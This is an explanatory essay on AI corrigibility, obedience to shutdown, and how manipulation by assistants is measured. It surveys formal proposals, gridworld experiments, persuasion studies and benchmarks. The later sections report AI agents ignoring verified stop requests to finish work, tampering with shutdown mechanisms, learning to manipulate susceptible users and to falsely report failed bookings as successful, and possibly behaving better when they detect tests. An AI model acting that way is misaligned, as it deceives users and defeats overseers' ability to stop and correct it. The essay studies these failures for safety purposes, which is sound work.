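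According to *Corrigibility should be an AI's only goal* (2024), a summary of the proposal, Harms's formal measure is roughly empowerment multiplied by low impact, so the AI needs both. With invented scores, an AI that triples its principal's power with little disruption gets 3 × 0.9 = 2.7, while one that increases it tenfold but severely disrupts the world gets 10 × 0.1 = 1. Harms also tried to discourage manipulation by penalising the AI for shifting people's values away from what they would have been without it, though he considered this a rough attempt. He has since concluded that his formula would give an AI an incentive to ruin the world. However, the proposal as a whole doesn't depend on the formula. In *3a. Towards Formal Corrigibility*, Harms (2024) had already argued that finding a simple concept that people can point to matters more than training an AI on a precise measure.

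Potham and Harms therefore include dozens of short stories, each labelled as corrigible or not, which developers could use for training. In one, the principal gets drunk every Friday, which makes them less able to correct the AI. Stopping the drinking by drugging them without permission would increase their power, and they would probably be glad of it afterwards. But the AI is wary of manipulation and of the unforeseen effects of such a drastic step. It suggests that they stop, offers them a drug that would take away the desire to drink, and accepts their refusal. In another, the AI follows a principal who is trying to relax, so that they can monitor it. This is labelled corrigible, since the AI backs off in a particular situation when told to, but many people would find it unbearable.

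Other people get much less protection in the stories. The corrigible AI warns its principal and suggests disabling a burglar rather than killing him, but it kills him if the principal insists. It also sets up a camera to photograph strangers without their consent. Potham and Harms accept that the design needs external safeguards, including legal liability for principals and technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal orders.

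They propose to train models of different sizes on such material and check whether corrigibility survives as the models get more capable, but they report no results. In an October 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Harms said that essentially no empirical work had followed. *AI Corrigibility Debate* records a disagreement between Harms and Jeremy Gillen, a former colleague who shares his view that superintelligent AI could soon wipe out humanity. Harms considers the proposal the most plausible way to build a superintelligent AI without losing control of it. Gillen doubts that it would make the AI behave any better on an early attempt.

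## When these criteria make an AI less helpful

An AI built only to be corrigible will carry out its principal's mistakes, as will any AI that strictly obeys. The other criteria also rule out some useful behaviour. Before deciding how strictly to apply a criterion, a designer needs to know how much less helpful it would make the AI.

### Obeying people who make mistakes

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) models a person who repeatedly orders a robot to take one of several actions, and a robot that decides each time whether to obey. Both want the same outcome, but only the person knows how much each feature of an action, such as its price or speed, matters. The robot has to learn this from the orders, as a CIRL agent would.

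The person makes mistakes. They order each action with probability proportional to exp(value/β), so someone with β near zero almost always orders the best action, while someone with a very large β orders almost at random. The robot's *obedience* is the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage* is the extra reward it expects from choosing its own action instead of following the order.

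Suppose one of two actions is worth 2 more than the other, and β = 2. The person orders the better one with probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73, so a blindly obedient robot loses 0.27 × 2 ≈ 0.54 per order on average. A robot that has learned what the person wants always picks the better action, so its autonomy advantage is 0.54 and its obedience is 73%. If β = 4, the person orders the better action only 62% of the time, and the advantage rises to 0.76.

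Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on its average estimate of the person's preferences, never does worse in expectation than a blindly obedient one. The two do equally well only if the person never makes mistakes. As the first robot learns, it ends up following only the orders that are optimal. It has more to gain from overruling an unreliable person, but it learns that person's preferences more slowly because their orders are noisier evidence.

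These results assume that the robot's model includes everything the person cares about. In simulations with ten actions, ten features and β = 2, robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features still did better than robots that always obeyed, and they obeyed more often than with the correct model. Robots whose models were missing features obeyed too little, and could do worse than if they had always followed orders.

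Suppose a travel assistant is given the price of each train but not whether it is direct. Its user always takes the direct train, which is usually the most expensive, so the assistant infers that she likes paying more. One day every train is direct, so she orders the £30 ticket, but the assistant buys her the £70 one instead.

The paper proposes a check for features missing from the robot's model. The robot obeys its first ten orders and counts how many it would have followed if each had been the only order it had seen. It should follow nearly all of them, because some set of preferences usually makes any single order the best choice. If it would have refused several, its model is probably missing features, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, the check helped robots whose models were missing features and did not harm the others.

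The check would work for the travel assistant if the woman sometimes ordered a £45 direct train when there were also trains at £30 and £70, because no simple preference for low or high prices makes the middle one best. But if the direct train were the most expensive in all ten orders, the check would find nothing wrong.

Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their model leaves out one reason to obey permanently, which is that people may mind being overruled. The reward depends only on which action the robot takes, so overruling someone carries no penalty in itself. In the example with two actions, the reward increases by 2 each time the robot overrules an order. If the person's dislike of being overruled outweighs that gain, the obedient robot serves them better.

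How much obedience reduces an AI's helpfulness also depends on what the AI is told to do. Milli and colleagues say that a self-driving car should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in the snow, but shouldn't let a child switch on manual driving by accident. Stopping by mistake is usually safer than driving by mistake, so a designer can require strict obedience to shutdown requests and give the AI more discretion over other orders.

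### Fewer options and better decisions

An AI can also improve people's decisions by taking away their worst options. Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* by having 1,600 people play 16,000 rounds of a wildfire-fighting game. At each step, the player chose one burning tile to put out in a forest of 100 tiles arranged in a grid, while the fire spread at random from the other burning tiles.

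An AI agent scored every burning tile, and the system greyed out those that scored too far below the best one, so players couldn't select them. A setting from 0 to 1 controlled how much choice players had. At 1 they could pick any burning tile, and at 0 they could pick almost nothing but the top-scoring tile.

At the best setting, about 0.1, players' average reward was 29.65% better than that of people playing alone and 2.31% better than the AI's. The reward was roughly minus the number of tiles lost, so the 29.65% improvement presumably means that players lost about 30% fewer tiles, not that they saved 30% more.

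This system passes Turner's non-obstruction test on average for the goal of saving as much forest as possible, but it could fail for other goals. Suppose a player wants to save a cabin on one tile and succeeds in 80% of games when playing alone. If the system greys out the tile they need in half of the games they would have won, and they then lose the cabin, their success rate falls to 40%. The study can't show how often this would happen, because it scored only one goal.

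The same problem could arise when the person knows something the AI doesn't. Straitouri and colleagues give the example of a doctor who has talked to the patient. If the patient drives for a living and can't take a drug that causes drowsiness, the doctor may need the treatment that the system removed.

Even for a single goal, an average can hide the people a system harms. Suppose a doctor correctly identifies 60 of 100 scans alone and 80 with a system that narrows the possible diagnoses. The system might have corrected 25 mistakes and caused 5 new ones. In *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024) present a method that lets a designer cap how often people fail with a system when they would have succeeded alone. They found a trade-off between accuracy and this kind of harm in data from two studies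 of human predictions. A cap of 2 in 100 might therefore leave the doctor with fewer than 80 correct answers.

An override button, which the wildfire study didn't test, would let the player save the cabin and let the doctor choose the missing treatment. But people would again have to judge when to trust the AI, and sparing them that judgment is part of the system's appeal.

### Warning people about a fault

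In Thornley's version of the shutdown problem, an AI must not try to prevent or cause a shutdown request. Suppose an infusion pump that controls a patient's painkillers detects that its flow sensor has failed. If the pump warns the nurse, she will switch it off, so the rule against causing requests seems to forbid the warning.

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, David Thorstad keeps the ban on preventing shutdown requests but drops the ban on causing them. He doesn't assume it is bad for an AI to encourage shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe. His paper is mainly about existential catastrophes, but the argument applies equally to the pump.

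A defender of the original rule could reply that it forbids only *trying* to cause a request, and that the pump is just reporting a fact. Ward and colleagues' test of intent suggests that this defence works only if the pump would still report the fault when the nurse was going to switch it off anyway. A pump that routinely reports every fault would, so it obeys the rule. A pump that reports the fault in order to get itself switched off would not, so it breaks the rule even though it is trying to protect the patient.

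Completely dropping the ban on causing shutdown requests would let an AI raise false alarms as well as true ones. A narrower exception would let it encourage shutdown only by giving people accurate information about a risk.

Permission to warn people doesn't give an AI a reason to do so. The indifferent chatbot that kept quiet about its fault to save 0.01 would still keep quiet. A designer would have to reward warnings and decide how likely a fault must be before the AI warns anyone. If a missed fault does the patient 500 units of harm and an unnecessary stop does 2, the pump should warn the nurse once the probability of a fault exceeds 2/502, or about 0.4%. More than 99% of warnings given near that threshold would be false, and the nurse might start to ignore them.

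### Not caring how long it runs

Thorstad also describes a design that removes one reason for an AI to resist shutdown by making it neutral about how long it runs. In 2026, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to have no preference between shorter and longer runs. The agents collected coins in small gridworlds, where pressing a button gave them extra time. They learned to choose each available length about equally often, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible for the length they chose.

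Suppose an agent can collect one coin in two steps, or two coins if it presses the button to extend its time to five steps. An ordinary agent presses the button and collects two coins, while the neutral agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. If the extra time allowed an agent to collect 100 coins instead of two, the neutral agent would average only 50.5.

Cullen and colleagues know that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, because it compares an agent only with the best it could do in the same time. An AI trained this way loses ordinary usefulness only if it can affect how long it runs. An assistant whose session always ends at five o'clock would lose nothing, but a cleaning robot might recharge its battery, and so keep running, only half the time.

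Thorstad suggests that an AI could instead prefer to continue until someone asks it to stop, and prefer to stop after that. He compares it to his dog, who wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to. Such an AI would lose no performance until someone asked it to stop. But it would have to care about the request, and the neutral design is meant for AIs that might not.

### Relying on a system that is costly to stop

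Caution rules out the indispensable agent, but not necessarily every system that people rely on. The result depends on how well those people could manage after a shutdown, compared with the neutral level.

Suppose an electricity network performed at a level of 0 when people ran it by hand, and software raises it to 100. If the operators keep their skills, stopping the software returns the network to 0, which caution allows. If they go five years without practice, stopping it causes blackouts and takes the network to −40. Caution therefore allows the software to be very useful, as long as people can still run the network without it.

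Keeping that ability costs money. Suppose training the operators costs 10 a year, and the company thinks there is a 5% chance each year that it will have to stop the software. The training prevents an expected loss of only 0.05 × 40 = 2 a year, so a company that looks only at averages will cancel the training. But the 5% is the company's own guess, and if the software develops a fault that takes the network to −30, untrained operators will have to leave it running because stopping it would be worse.

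For a pacemaker, helpfulness conflicts with obedience, which requires the device to stop on request, even if the request comes from a hacker or a faulty remote control. If the neutral level is the health of the untreated patient, stopping meets the caution condition even if the patient dies, because it only returns the patient to that level.

Carey and Everitt would ideally want shutdown to include a responsible return of control. A pacemaker, for example, could continue a simple, fixed rhythm. Operators of an electricity network might need an hour to take over. But a faulty AI would stay in charge during that hour, and people are most likely to request a shutdown when they think the AI is faulty.

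### Alice's two requests

If Alice tells her assistant to refuse her requests for fast food and later asks for some, Turner's test would allow the assistant to refuse. If she can still phone the restaurant herself, she is no worse off than she would be without an assistant. But refusing would break a rule that an AI must follow a person's latest instruction.

*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) offers one way to interpret her first request. People who know they will face temptation value ways to bind themselves, such as not keeping junk food at home, whereas people who discount the future because they are uncertain about it prefer flexibility. Alice asked for a binding rule, so she probably expected temptation, which is a reason to hold her to the rule. But she may not have foreseen being stuck at a motorway service station where a burger is the only hot meal.

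Another approach is to ask which of her preferences Alice wants to take priority. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) argues that any account of someone's best interests depends on such meta-preferences. It points out that this holds even if a designer asks what Alice would want with full information, no pressure and time to think, because those requirements are themselves meta-preferences. Her first request looks like a meta-preference, since it puts health above craving. Her second might be a craving, or she might have decided that she no longer wants to live by such rules.

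The assistant may not be able to tell which it is. Suppose it thinks her request is a craving with probability q, and otherwise that she has a good reason. Compared with ordering at once, its other options have these values to her:

| | Craving | Good reason | Best when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order at once | 0 | 0 | q is below 1/3 |
| Wait an hour, then order if she still wants it | 2 | −1 | q is between 1/3 and 8/9 |
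| Refuse | 3 | −9 | q is above 8/9 |

With these numbers, a short delay is best over a wide range, because many cravings pass and waiting an hour does little harm. Alice could have chosen the delay herself when she made her first request.

Teaching and therapy raise the same conflict, but the person gives less guidance about how they want to be influenced. Someone who signs up for French lessons has agreed to exercises she may resent next week, but a schoolchild may never have agreed to be taught. A therapy client usually wants to change but doesn't know in advance which beliefs to give up. In both cases influence may be the main thing the AI offers, so objectives that recommend inaction would remove most of its value.

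Carroll and colleagues point out that people usually help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count, and hope that AI can do the same. That seems reasonable for an AI tutor correcting someone's grammar, but less so for a therapy chatbot, because a bias that would affect a few dozen clients of one human therapist could affect millions of users.

### Leaving harmful goals unprotected

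Nobody wants an AI to protect a poisoner's ability to poison people, but the AI can refuse to help even if the protected set includes the poisoner's goal. The refusal passes Turner's test because it leaves the poisoner no worse off than if the AI were switched off.

If the AI goes beyond refusing and warns the victim, the poisoner is worse off than if the AI were switched off. The test therefore forbids the warning unless the designer has excluded the poisoner's goal.

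The AI can't see people's goals, however, and must base its actions on what they do. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to open a locked door, and ten of them are burglars. Excluding burglary from the protected set doesn't allow the AI to report all 1,000 to the police, because the other 990 want to get into their own homes, and that goal is still protected.

Excluding a goal doesn't weaken obedience either. Suppose a home assistant is on the phone to an ambulance service about the poisoned victim, and the poisoner tells it to shut down. A shutdown-instructable assistant has to obey. Carey and Everitt accept that people may make harmful requests, and say designers must then add side-constraints that reduce the user's control. One such constraint could let the assistant finish the call before it shuts down. But the assistant could then also delay shutdown when it wrongly believes there is an emergency.

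Someone also has to decide which goals to exclude. A general rule might leave out any goal that a person can achieve only by making others less able to achieve theirs. This would exclude murder, but also winning a chess match or getting the only job available. The designer would still have to judge which losses are unfair.

A company could make the list of goals, but it might leave out moving to a rival's product. The law provides a ready-made list, but some countries' laws forbid criticising the government. Carey and Everitt suggest that control by some democratic process may be better than control by individual users, though they warn that inappropriate requests could still occur. They also think more controllable AI would make it easier to hold designers and users accountable for what it does, which would give people some protection when the list is wrong.

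### Ways to relax a criterion

A designer who finds a criterion too restrictive can allow a tolerance, such as the cap on how often a system causes failures that people would have avoided alone. With a cap of 1%, a hospital that reads 100,000 scans a year could have up to 1,000 such failures, and they might all affect patients with the same rare disease. A missed sprain also counts the same as a missed tumour.

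Consent given in advance lets people choose their own exceptions, as Alice did. Binding consent may apply in situations that nobody foresaw, but people may gradually withdraw consent if they are allowed to. *Not Now, Ask Later* (2021), a study of habit-change software, found that users weakened their restrictions over time while expecting to strengthen them again soon. People who don't realise they will be tempted may need a commitment most, but they are also unlikely to ask for one.

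Another option is to limit each exception to one domain. An assistant might be free to correct spelling without asking, but have to obey every request to stop. This works less well when a decision belongs to several domains. If Alice lets the assistant overrule her about food but not about money, it isn't clear whether it may overrule her about ordering a takeaway. Evidence from one domain also may not carry over to another, and Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a toy game.

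With a reversible default, the AI starts with the setting that helps most people, and anyone can change it. The wildfire game could hide poor options behind a "show all" button, and Alice could cancel the one-hour delay. But the craving that the delay was meant to outlast could lead her to cancel it. Many people will never change a default, so whoever chooses it in effect decides for them. A setting can also be easier to reverse than its effects. The network's operators can switch back to manual control at any time, but after five years they may no longer know how to use it.

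## Checking a trained system for obstruction and manipulation

Turner said that nobody can work out how a real person would act for every goal they might have. An assessor can avoid part of this problem by picking two goals, finding people who have each one, and watching what they do with and without the assistant.

### The changed-preference test

The assessor recruits groups of people that are alike except for one preference and lets half of each group consult the assistant. If the assistant leaves people in control of their choices, those choices should still depend on what they wanted beforehand.

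In an invented example, phone A is light and phone B is supposed to have a long-lasting battery. Some participants care most about weight, so they start out preferring A, and the others care most about the battery and prefer B.

| | Prefer A, choose A | Prefer B, choose A | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
| With the assistant | 95% | 70% | 25 points |

Suppose each person values the phone they prefer at 10 and the other at 0. The assistant raises the first group's average payoff from 9 to 9.5 but lowers the second group's from 9 to 3, so it fails Turner's non-obstruction test for the second group's goal.

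But accurate information could produce the same figures. If the assistant truthfully told people that phone B's battery fails within months, anyone who wanted a long-lasting battery had a good reason to buy A. They still wanted the same thing from a phone, and the payoffs above are wrong for them.

To tell the two explanations apart, the assessor needs a control group who read a complete and accurate fact sheet about both phones and never talk to the assistant. If 95% and 70% of them also choose A, the facts explain the smaller gap. If the figures are 92% and 20%, the gap is 72 points, and most of the fall to 25 points came from something else. The cause could be pressure or selective quotation, or the assistant may have explained the facts better than the sheet did. Another group could talk to a chatbot that has the same facts but no stake in the sale.

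With 100 people for each preference in each condition, the 47-point difference between gaps of 72 and 25 points would have a margin of error of about 14 points, so it would be clear. To detect a difference of 5 points, the assessor would need about 800 people in each group.

### Experiments with real people

The largest published experiments measure how persuasive chatbots are. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The AIs included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The control group chatted about something non-political.

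| Human persuaders | Points they moved people | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Debaters who then practised against the AI still trailed it by 4.1 points. The lead disappeared only when the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a debater, which cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. In the fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7.

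These results show that the AIs can persuade people when told to. They don't show whether people's new views served their goals better or worse, so they don't test non-obstruction. Among people who had opposed the policy, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to a human, depending on the group of persuaders. This shift would shrink the gap in a changed-preference test, but without a neutral fact sheet for comparison, we can't tell how much of it came from good information.

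Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, which is some reason for suspicion. People also couldn't tell when a persuader was misleading them. Their sense that the persuader had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were false. An assessor who relies on users to report deception will therefore miss a lot of it.

Google DeepMind's own evaluation tests for manipulation more directly. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with questions about public policy, finance and health. In one condition, they gave the model a covert goal and told it to use manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards instead of talking to the model.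 Afterwards, participants could commit to an action or back their choice with money.

The model used manipulative techniques when told to, and its conversations could change what people believed and did. But how often it used them didn't consistently predict how much it influenced people. Results also differed between topics and countries, so a good result for health advice in Britain is weak evidence about financial advice in India.

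The cards resemble the fact sheet in the changed-preference test, except that the researchers chose them to favour one option. The comparison therefore shows what a conversation adds to slanted reading, but it doesn't show how either compares with balanced information. Both versions of the model had a covert goal, so the experiment also can't show whether Gemini would try to steer someone when nobody had given it a reason to. An experiment like this can't directly test the harm condition in the EU AI Act either, because it would be unethical to cause participants significant harm.

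### Scoring what a model writes

Large human studies are slow and expensive, so other researchers score a model's replies to simulated users. For *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours they think support human agency, such as asking clarifying questions and leaving important decisions to the user. For each behaviour, one language model wrote 500 messages from imaginary users, and another, OpenAI's o3, marked the replies.

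In the part on "value manipulation", the user has an odd value, such as a fondness for palindromes, that conflicts with a conventional one, such as money. The test is whether the assistant helps the user act on the odd value or steers them back to the conventional one. The average score was 42.1%, where higher is better. Meta's models averaged 56.2% and xAI's 52.0%. Anthropic's averaged 25.1%, the lowest of any developer, although they did best across the six behaviours overall.

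This resembles Turner's demand that an AI leave people free to pursue goals its designers didn't expect. But the benchmark scores only one reply, and no real person makes a choice afterwards. Suppose a woman wants flat 131 because of its number, and it costs £100 a month more than flat 132. An assistant that reminds her of the price may be steering her or giving her a fact she would want. Her choice afterwards would help to show which.

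To validate o3's marking, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people rate 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3's scores matched the average human score more closely (0.58) than individual raters' scores matched the average of the others (0.32). Even so, people disagree a good deal about what supporting agency looks like.

Scores can also change sharply between versions of a model. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on keeping social boundaries, such as declining to act as someone's partner, while Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%.

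The CogManip benchmark uses longer conversations, of four turns each. Yue and colleagues ran 13 models through 1,000 scenarios. GPT-4o played the user and also gave each of 15 manipulative strategies a score from 0 to 10. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 all averaged above 30 out of 150, significantly more than the other nine models. GPT-5.4 scored lower despite being about as capable, which suggests that ability alone doesn't determine the score.

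These scores are hard to interpret as a measure of how models normally behave. Every model received a hidden objective and a description of the user's weaknesses. The judge was told not to give a zero lightly, and that even one extra sentence of empathy could count if the model had planned it. The judge's scores correlated with those of human annotators at 0.46, so they account for only about a fifth of the variation in the human scores.

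Yue and colleagues also report that users resisted less when models manipulated more, with a correlation of −0.89. But the same judge scored both manipulation and resistance, and the simulated users were told to waver 30% to 60% of the time when the AI targeted one of their weaknesses. The benchmark is more useful as a rough test of intent and covertness, because the judge reads the model's written plan as well as what it tells the user. It doesn't test whether a real person would have chosen differently.

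### Requests to stop

Shutdown tests correspond more closely to a formal condition, obedience, because an assessor can force a shutdown request. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) adds a stop request to a recording of an agent at work and checks whether the agent agrees to stop. It reports 63,000 such tests on seven models, using programming tasks and real developers' sessions. The agents could verify that a request came from their operator.

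Most models nearly always stopped when asked. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 failed to stop in at most 0.3% of tests in any setting, while Qwen 3.8 27B failed in 11.7% of tests on one set of tasks. Some agents confirmed that the request was genuine and carried on anyway, often saying they wanted to finish the work. Biyani and colleagues cite a related 2026 study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which some models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task.

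When the agents had no way to check a request, refusals generally became more common. Fable 5's refusal rate on one set of tasks rose from 0% to 23%. Some of the models that obeyed genuine requests most reliably were also easy to stop with fake ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, stopped for 26 of 32 fake requests. The formal condition doesn't define which messages count as a request from the person, so an assessor has to decide that first. Otherwise the test could fail an agent that ignores an intruder or pass one that obeys.

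A clean record is weaker evidence when many of the tests come from the same session. Four models never refused in 3,000 tests each on the developers' sessions, but there were only 50 sessions. If the tests were independent, an assessor could be 95% confident that each model's refusal rate was below about 0.1%. If a model always behaved the same way within a session, that limit would be about 6%.

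The tests also leave out vigilance. Biyani and colleagues note that an agent that manipulates its operator into never asking for shutdown would count as fully compliant. The tests don't show that a system has stopped, because they record the agent's stated plan and block any further commands. A subagent that kept running elsewhere wouldn't appear in the results.

### Manipulation learned from user feedback

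A model may also treat most people well and manipulate a few. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how ordinary training could produce this. They repeatedly trained small language models, mainly Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of simulated users. In a therapy-style setting, some simulated users gave better ratings when the chatbot encouraged a harmful habit. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the chatbot learned to encourage their habits while behaving properly with everyone else.

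An average would almost completely hide a failure that affects only a few people. Suppose an assistant leaves the 80-point gap in the changed-preference test intact for 98% of people and reduces it to zero for the other 2%. The overall gap is then 78.4 points, and a study with 800 people in each group would probably not detect the 1.6-point drop. The assessor therefore has to recruit enough of the people most at risk and report their results separately.

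Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity had the same weakness. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored no differently from the original. Mixing safety examples into the training improved benchmark scores but did little to stop the harmful advice.

Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings, but not straightforwardly for a booking assistant. Before the filter was added, the assistant had learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, and with the filter it learned to talk people out of booking at all. That is probably worse for an assessor, because a customer will eventually discover a missing ticket but may never question advice not to book.

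Williams and colleagues also read the reasoning that the trained models wrote before replying. It nearly always justified the harmful advice as being for the user's own good. A judge that looks for a plan to manipulate, as CogManip's does, could miss manipulation justified this way.

The users in these experiments were simulated, so the results show what a model can learn from a certain kind of feedback, but not how often real people give it. The experiments come closest to testing an incentive, because the researchers chose the reward and observed what the model learned to do to get it. A later study of Claude's users provided evidence about real feedback.

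### What happens in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from a week in December 2025. The team, which included researchers at Anthropic, Claude's developer, looked for conversations that might lead people to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act against their values.

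The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, for example by confirming a delusion, which appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe cases of any kind were more common in chats about relationships and lifestyle (around 8%) than in chats about software (under 1%).

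Besides measuring the risk of harm, the researchers looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user who regretted sending a message the AI had written. They found distorted actions in 0.018% of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048%. The true figures are probably higher, because someone who regrets following the advice may never come back to say so.

Claude Opus 4.5 was the classifier, and more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. This standard is lenient, because a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe".

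In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received more approval than average. This fits Williams and colleagues' concern, since training on those ratings could reward potentially harmful conversations. The share of such conversations also seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why. One possible reason is that different people started leaving feedback.

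Field data avoids the artificial goals and invented users of the benchmarks, but it has no baseline. When Claude confirms a person's suspicions, the transcript can't show what that person would have done without Claude. They might have found the same encouragement on a web forum, or they might have talked to a friend and dropped the idea.

### Simulated people, recognisable tests and slow harm

For the changed-preference test, an assessor can run the same simulated user twice and change only the preference, which is impossible with real people. Simulation also makes it practical to try thousands of combinations and find the ones where choices stop depending on preferences. But simulated users reflect somebody's assumptions about how people respond to pressure, as with CogManip's instruction to waver. The assessor should therefore repeat the worrying cases, and a sample of the reassuring ones,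 with real people.

A model may also behave better when it detects that it is being tested. Biyani and colleagues used two other language models to estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. The estimates averaged about 0.95 or higher for shutdown tests built from standard programming benchmarks and 0.79 for those built from real developers' sessions, about the same as for a reference set of genuine use (0.81). Real material clearly makes the tests look more like genuine use to other models, but this is only indirect evidence of what the tested model detects.

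In a changed-preference test, the assessor can keep signs of the test out of the conversation by having volunteers agree to take part and state their preferences beforehand, then use the assistant for a decision they actually have to make. Volunteers who are paid to pretend to want phone B may well tell the assistant about the arrangement, which would reveal the test.

Short tests will still miss harm that builds up over a long conversation. In some of the worst patterns Sharma and colleagues found, the AI confirmed a user's belief in a conspiracy over 30 to 50 exchanges, or wrote a user's romantic messages over 50 to 100. HumanAgencyBench stops after one reply and CogManip after four turns.

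Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months after a single conversation. The AI's effect on their views had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This decline is reassuring about single conversations, but much less so about an assistant that someone talks to every day.

Suppose such an assistant reduces the 80-point gap by 0.1 points a day. An assessor would need about 1.4 million people in each group to detect this in a one-day study. After a year the gap would have shrunk to about 44 points, and a hundred people in each group would be plenty.

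A year-long study also has to record what people want at the start, because someone who wanted a long-lasting battery in January may prefer a light phone by December. A control group without the assistant would show how much people's preferences change anyway. The group would have to go without the assistant for the whole year, which will be harder to arrange as more people depend on these systems.
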